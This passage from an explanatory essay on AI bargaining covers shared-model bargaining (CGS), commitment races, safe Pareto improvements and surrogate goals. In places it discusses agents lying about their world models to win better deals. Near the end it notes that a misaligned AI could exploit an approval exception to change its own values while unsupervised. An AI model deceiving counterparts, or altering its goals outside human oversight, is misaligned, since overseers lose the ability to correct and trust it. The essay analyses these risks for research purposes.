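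Ordinary testing can miss an error like this. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had LLMs write the rules of a board game as code for a planning program to use. One tiebreak rule decided only 2.5% of random games, so a model that left it out could still get a perfect score when tested on random games. But the rule decided about half of the games between competent players, and a planner without it won 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for one with the full rules.

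If a rule comes up in a fraction q of random games, a test on N games misses it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. When q is 2.5%, a test on 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and one on 200 games misses it less than 1% of the time. If the rule comes up only once in 10,000 games, a test on 200 games misses it 98% of the time. Giving the LLM more example games didn't help, because it encoded the rules it was given and did not infer the missing one.

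CGS can help catch mistakes when the agents make different ones, because a gap between their reports could prompt someone to investigate. But the acceptance rule checks only that the models are close to each other. If both agents learned from the same data, or used the same LLM to write their models, they may omit the same rare event and still accept each other's reports.

### Effects outside bargaining

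Clifton also worries that the training could change how an agent behaves when it isn't bargaining. To use CGS, an agent may develop components that specify a world model and a utility function, and that find the actions with the highest expected value. It might then use those components for everything else. AI safety researchers have long regarded such agents as dangerous, because if an agent's utility function leaves out something people care about, the agent may sacrifice that thing entirely for a small gain elsewhere.

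Clifton therefore proposes that CGS should be alignment-preserving, meaning that adding it to a system should not make the system more likely to be misaligned. It should also preserve other useful properties, such as myopia (concern only for immediate outcomes). This matters partly because a misaligned system may still avoid the worst outcomes if it keeps the properties that make catastrophic bargaining failure less likely.

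Preserving myopia may conflict with the plan to extract models. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, nothing can be learned from its behaviour about how likely its actions are to lead to each result. A developer would have to supply such an agent's private model from outside, perhaps with an LLM. The agent would then be bargaining over the long-term consequences of agreements, and it is unclear whether it could do this well while remaining myopic. The proof uses a very strict definition of myopia, though, and some of this information could be learned from the behaviour of an agent that looked a few steps ahead.

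Developers could limit the side effects by keeping the bargaining procedure separate from the rest of the system. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, including Clifton, tested this for another bargaining method in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wanted LLM agents to respond to a threat to burn money as they would to a threat against their principal, without caring about burnt money in any other context.

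The approach with the fewest side effects used three separate prompts. The first had the LLM check whether the situation contained such a threat, the second had it translate the threat into an ordinary one, and the third, which didn't mention the method, had it respond. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, this approach changed the agents' behaviour by at most about 1–5%, depending on the LLM. Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training, changed behaviour by about 9%. A simple prompt changed it by more than 10% when the LLM answered without reasoning first.

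A developer could isolate CGS in the same way, by having the agent call a separate game-writing component only when it detects a bargaining problem. Habits of utility maximisation should then spread less easily than if the developer trained them into the whole system. But the study measured single decisions and benchmark answers from older LLMs, so it could have missed a longer planning horizon, which might show up only when an agent works on its own for days.

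## Whether bargainers would accept a shared model, and methods that need less agreement

CGS helps only if agents are willing to use it, and an agent that can make binding commitments may prefer to commit to its demands before anyone proposes a shared model. *The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents could end up racing to commit first.

Kokotajlo had in mind agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only yield or crash. But if both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, when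 it knows less.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they go to war.

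These two standards can lead to very different divisions. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of computing power, and agent 1 can use at most 50 of them. The Nash solution gives each agent 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives agent 1 about 33 and agent 2 about 67, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If agent 1 insists on 50 and agent 2 insists on 67, no division satisfies both.

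### Committing now to agree on a model later

Clifton replied to Kokotajlo in the comments, probably some time after December 2020, with a proposal that closely resembles CGS. An agent could commit now to a procedure in which it and a future bargaining partner agree on a world-model, using whatever they know by then, and apply a solution concept such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky to it. This would let the agent commit early without being stuck with its early beliefs. It would still have to decide in advance which solution concepts and which ways of agreeing on a model it would accept.

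Kokotajlo thought this might be a reasonable commitment but asked about otherwise cooperative agents that don't want to agree on a world-model. Other commitments had looked good at first but turned out to be dangerous, so Kokotajlo wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe.

Clifton agreed that the details were unclear and suggested a "deliberation module", a trusted component that generates and examines arguments. The agent would follow the procedure unless its counterpart's reasons convinced the module otherwise. Kokotajlo liked the idea, as long as the module reasoned from universal principles and natural focal points instead of from what would work best given its current beliefs. Otherwise the module would be open to the same threats as the agent it was supposed to protect.

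Neither of them said how to build such a module, and it may bring back part of the original problem. If an agent can drop its procedure when given good arguments, a counterpart that dislikes the procedure has a reason to keep arguing. The module would have to distinguish principled refusals from self-serving ones, and a clever counterpart would make its self-serving refusals look principled.

### Why an agent might choose not to look

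Agents that can make their commitments depend on each other's might seem to have an easy way out of the race: look at what the other has committed to, then choose something compatible. Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), explains in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026) why they might not take it. The argument concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who bargain through programs that can respond to each other, and it runs as follows:

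1. Before choosing his program, Bob can find out what Alice's program would demand, for example from a server that both of them trust.
2. Alice can make her program's demands depend on whether Bob looked. If she can't, she can watch the server and lock in high demands once he has looked.
3. Bob probably looked because he wants to adapt to what he finds, which is some evidence that he will concede. Alice therefore has a reason to demand more from a Bob who looked.
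4. Bob can foresee this. Looking removes the risk of conflict but probably gets him a worse deal. Not looking risks conflict but gets him a better deal if Alice's demands turn out to be compatible with his.

Suppose Bob would get 30 out of 100 if he looked. If he doesn't look, he demands 50, which he gets if Alice accepts, and he gets nothing if they fight. Committing blindly is then better for him if he thinks Alice is more than 60% likely to accept. At 70% he expects 35, so he commits, and even if his estimate is right they fight 30% of the time. If he would instead lose 50 in a fight, he needs to be more than 80% sure. Worse losses from fighting make blind commitment less attractive, but an optimistic agent may still choose it.

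Bob could also commit blindly to a program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with Alice's. But Alice can write a clause that demands more from programs of that kind, which leaves Bob with the same problem. The two also can't count on reasoning their way to the same answer, because even agents that share a decision theory may model the problem differently or notice different evidence. DiGiovanni concludes only that capable agents aren't guaranteed to coordinate, not that conflict between them is inevitable.

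DiGiovanni doesn't discuss CGS, but the argument seems to apply in part. A CGS policy lets the counterpart's report influence the deal. A counterpart that recognises such a policy may take it as a sign of flexibility and exaggerate its report, or refuse to report and demand more. Whether holding out benefits the counterpart depends on the CGS agent's default policy. In noisy Chicken, a counterpart that always insists averages −3, as calculated earlier, but it would get 4 every time if the default were always to yield. CGS agents therefore need a fairly tough default policy, but this makes the outcome worse when two honest agents refuse each other by chance.

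The parallel is also incomplete, because Bob fears learning what Alice will demand, whereas a CGS report describes the situation. DiGiovanni warns against extending the argument to all information. For example, DiGiovanni rejects the claim that Bob would ignore every SPI offer because responding to one means "moving second", unless someone can explain why learning about that particular offer would leave Bob worse off. There is such an explanation for CGS, because the agreed game determines who gets what, whereas an SPI can leave both sides' demands unchanged.

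### Does CGS need a Nash equilibrium?

For the same reason, DiGiovanni doubts that AI bargainers will play a Nash equilibrium. Playing one would, in effect, require each agent to predict the other correctly. Agents that can choose from a huge range of conditional commitments will be uncertain about each other, and some will have a reason to stay uncertain until they have committed.

One of the objections DiGiovanni answers is that rational players can learn their way to equilibrium, which Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 under certain conditions. But Bob's past choices reflected beliefs that he has since revised, and he may have made them when much less was at stake, so it is unclear how Alice should extrapolate from them. In Clifton's ultimatum game, for example, a million rounds of ordinary play don't reveal what the Responder will do in a one-off game.

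Another objection is that rational agents can predict each other by introspection. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that rational agents fall into several clusters, and that introspection works only within a cluster. People often depart from equilibrium models even in simple games, which counts against the claim that real behaviour fits them. Bayesian Nash equilibrium doesn't fix the problem either, because it allows for uncertainty about private information but still assumes that each agent knows how the other's information translates into action.

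DiGiovanni would instead model each agent as an individual making a decision under uncertainty, and ask what it could plausibly believe about the others.

This criticism affects CGS's predictions about the principals much more than the way its agents solve their agreed game. When two CGS agents solve that game, they follow a solution concept that both have already accepted. Neither has to predict the other, and a rule that picks a fair division would do as well as one that picks an equilibrium. But Clifton also uses equilibrium to predict which policies the principals will choose, including how much their agents will lie in noisy Chicken. If the principals can't predict each other's choices, that calculation is a poor guide to how honest the reports will be.

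### Bargaining over the description itself

Even agents willing to agree on a model may end up with a bad one. Game theorists modeled a similar negotiation in 2016, in which two agents sort the same things into different categories and bargain over a common scheme. If their disagreements are concentrated in one area, the bargaining is zero-sum. If they disagree widely, it isn't zero-sum, but in the only equilibrium they relabel something that both had put in the same category. Both would do better with a cooperative solution that keeps this point of agreement.

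The simplest form of CGS avoids this outcome when the agents are honest, because averaging two identical reports leaves the number unchanged. If one agent lies, the common model can contradict something both believe. For example, if both believe a payoff is 3 but one reports 4, the common model will have 3.5.

The 2016 result seems more relevant to agents that negotiate a model piece by piece, as two language models might when arguing over a shared draft. Each could give up a correct entry in return for a concession elsewhere, and they would then solve a game that neither believes is accurate. The comparison is limited because the 2016 agents bargain over the categories themselves, while CGS agents have reason to care about the model only for the deal it produces. Two agents that trade away a correct entry might still reach an acceptable deal if the entry has little effect on it.

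### Methods that need less agreement

In several other methods from the same researchers, agents share something other than a whole model. Stastny and colleagues, who ran the LOLA experiments, proposed meta-bargaining, in which each developer trains policies for several bargaining solutions and the agents first agree on which one to use. In the computing-power example, agent 1 could be ready to play either solution and would accept 33 units from an agent that can play only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

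Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk built "norm-adaptive" policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances, and found that these policies cooperated significantly more. Some bargaining failure remained because of a trade-off between cooperating reliably and being hard to exploit. For example, a counterpart that knows Agent 1 will settle for 33 has no reason to offer it 50.

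Conditional disclosure deals with private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, AAAI 2023) studies programs that reveal what they know depending on what the other program commits to. A strong state might prove its strength only to a rival whose program will respond with a better offer and won't exploit the details. This could prevent the war over private information in the earlier example. However, the analysis uses Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so the agents need a shared game and prior before they begin. CGS might supply these, which would make the two methods complementary.

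SPIs take the agents' demands as given and try to make disagreement less harmful. With a surrogate goal, for example, an agent designs its successor to care slightly more about something harmless, such as whether someone presses a certain button, than about the agent's own goal. If the successor responds to threats involving the button as it would to threats against the original goal, a threatener can use the button instead, and carrying out the threat does little harm.

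Renegotiation programs achieve something similar without new goals. In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), agents A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands 50% of the influence over those values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs make these same demands. But if the demands clash and each program detects that the other is also a renegotiation program, both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. If the proposals match, they fight without the devices and so avoid the worst outcome.

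Agents might fear that agreeing to this would encourage the other side to demand more. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarizes a 2024 paper in which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé address that fear. They construct strategies that agents plausibly have individual reasons to adopt. If everyone adopts them, each agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as in its least preferred trade outcome. Roughly, an agent offers only fallbacks that are no better for its counterpart than conceding everything, so the counterpart gains nothing by provoking a conflict to get one.

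In the earlier threat example, such a guarantee would limit the Target's loss to 2 instead of 10. It would help little in the territory example, where a state gets 0 if it concedes everything but expects 40 from war.

DiGiovanni lists three assumptions behind the result:

- The agents choose their commitments independently. Unpublished work suggests that the core argument survives without this, but the researchers still need to check.
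- An agent doesn't expect counterparts that opt out of the SPI to bargain harder against those that take part. The argument for this is that bargaining harder would forfeit the fallback. It may fail if agents set their demands using a crude signal, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. One of the paper's algorithms also needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.
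- Each agent can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, which requires much more transparency than exchanging reports.

| Method | What the agents must share | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CGS | Ways to merge their models and solve the result | They lie about their models or refuse |
| Meta-bargaining | The game and at least one bargaining solution | Adaptable agents get worse deals |
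| Conditional disclosure | The game and a prior | They start from different priors |
| Surrogate goals | Confidence that the target treats both kinds of threat alike | The threatener doubts it and makes a real threat |
| Renegotiation | Verifiable programs and a fallback both prefer to conflict | They fear that taking part invites higher demands |

### Do SPIs still need a common game?

Clifton suggested in 2021 that SPIs seem to need a shared, explicit game, and formally they still do. DiGiovanni defines an SPI relative to a single game, with one set of actions and payoffs, and the improvement must hold in that game whatever programs the agents started with. If the agents perceive different games, a change may be an SPI in one but not in the other.

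Some SPIs require agreement on much less than a full model. Agents A and B could disagree completely about who would win a fight and still agree that a fight without doomsday devices is better than one with them. They only need to rank those two outcomes the same way. This would fail if A, like the player who had never heard of Scissors, didn't know that the devices existed.

Other SPIs depend on something very like a common model. One of DiGiovanni's examples is simulated conflict, where agents that fail to reach a deal honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose, as in the territory example, that each state puts its own chance of winning at 80% and so expects 70 from a real war. If each expects the simulator to match its estimate, each expects 80 from a simulated war, which has no costs, and both accept. If they learn that the simulator gives each side a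 50% chance, each expects only 50 and both refuse. To use this SPI, the states must first agree on a simulator, which is close to the problem that CGS addresses.

SPIs also have a selection problem, since agents may insist on different ones. The 2024 strategies avoid this problem by having each agent offer a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of a single one.

### What developers would have to coordinate on

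In the 2021 overview of the Center's research, Clifton argued that nothing guarantees good agreements unless someone coordinates how agents model their situation and choose among deals. AI developers could agree on standards for this, and Stefan Torges wrote some initial thoughts that year on how they might do so. Developers may be better placed to agree than their agents because they can talk before anyone has committed to a demand.

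Clifton also suggested that developers could jointly fine-tune their systems in simulations of rare, high-stakes encounters, even after deployment. Kokotajlo thought this possible but unlikely without a special effort, because developers might not worry about the problem at all, and if they did, they would distrust proposals from their rivals.

Perhaps developers could leave the matter to capable AI advisers. In another exchange with Clifton, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should also be good at forecasting disaster, so it would warn its owners. Clifton was less sure that leaders would delegate only to systems that could forecast disaster well. They might see that a system excels in many areas and wrongly assume it is as good at predicting conflict.

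Developers would have to do less under the Center's current agenda than under CGS, because a single company can avoid ruling out SPIs without consulting its rivals. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If the AI could no longer reach any humans, the rule would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal, so DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. Developers may reasonably hesitate to add the exception, because a misaligned AI could misuse it to change its own goals when no one is there to check.

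The agenda, published in April 2026, covers tests of whether AI models make commitments that rule out SPIs, research on when agents would choose to use them, and preparation for handing some of that research to AI systems. It does not include developing CGS. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists SPIs as one of two research streams, alongside experiments on the personality traits of language models, and reports that very limited staff capacity is holding back the SPI work.
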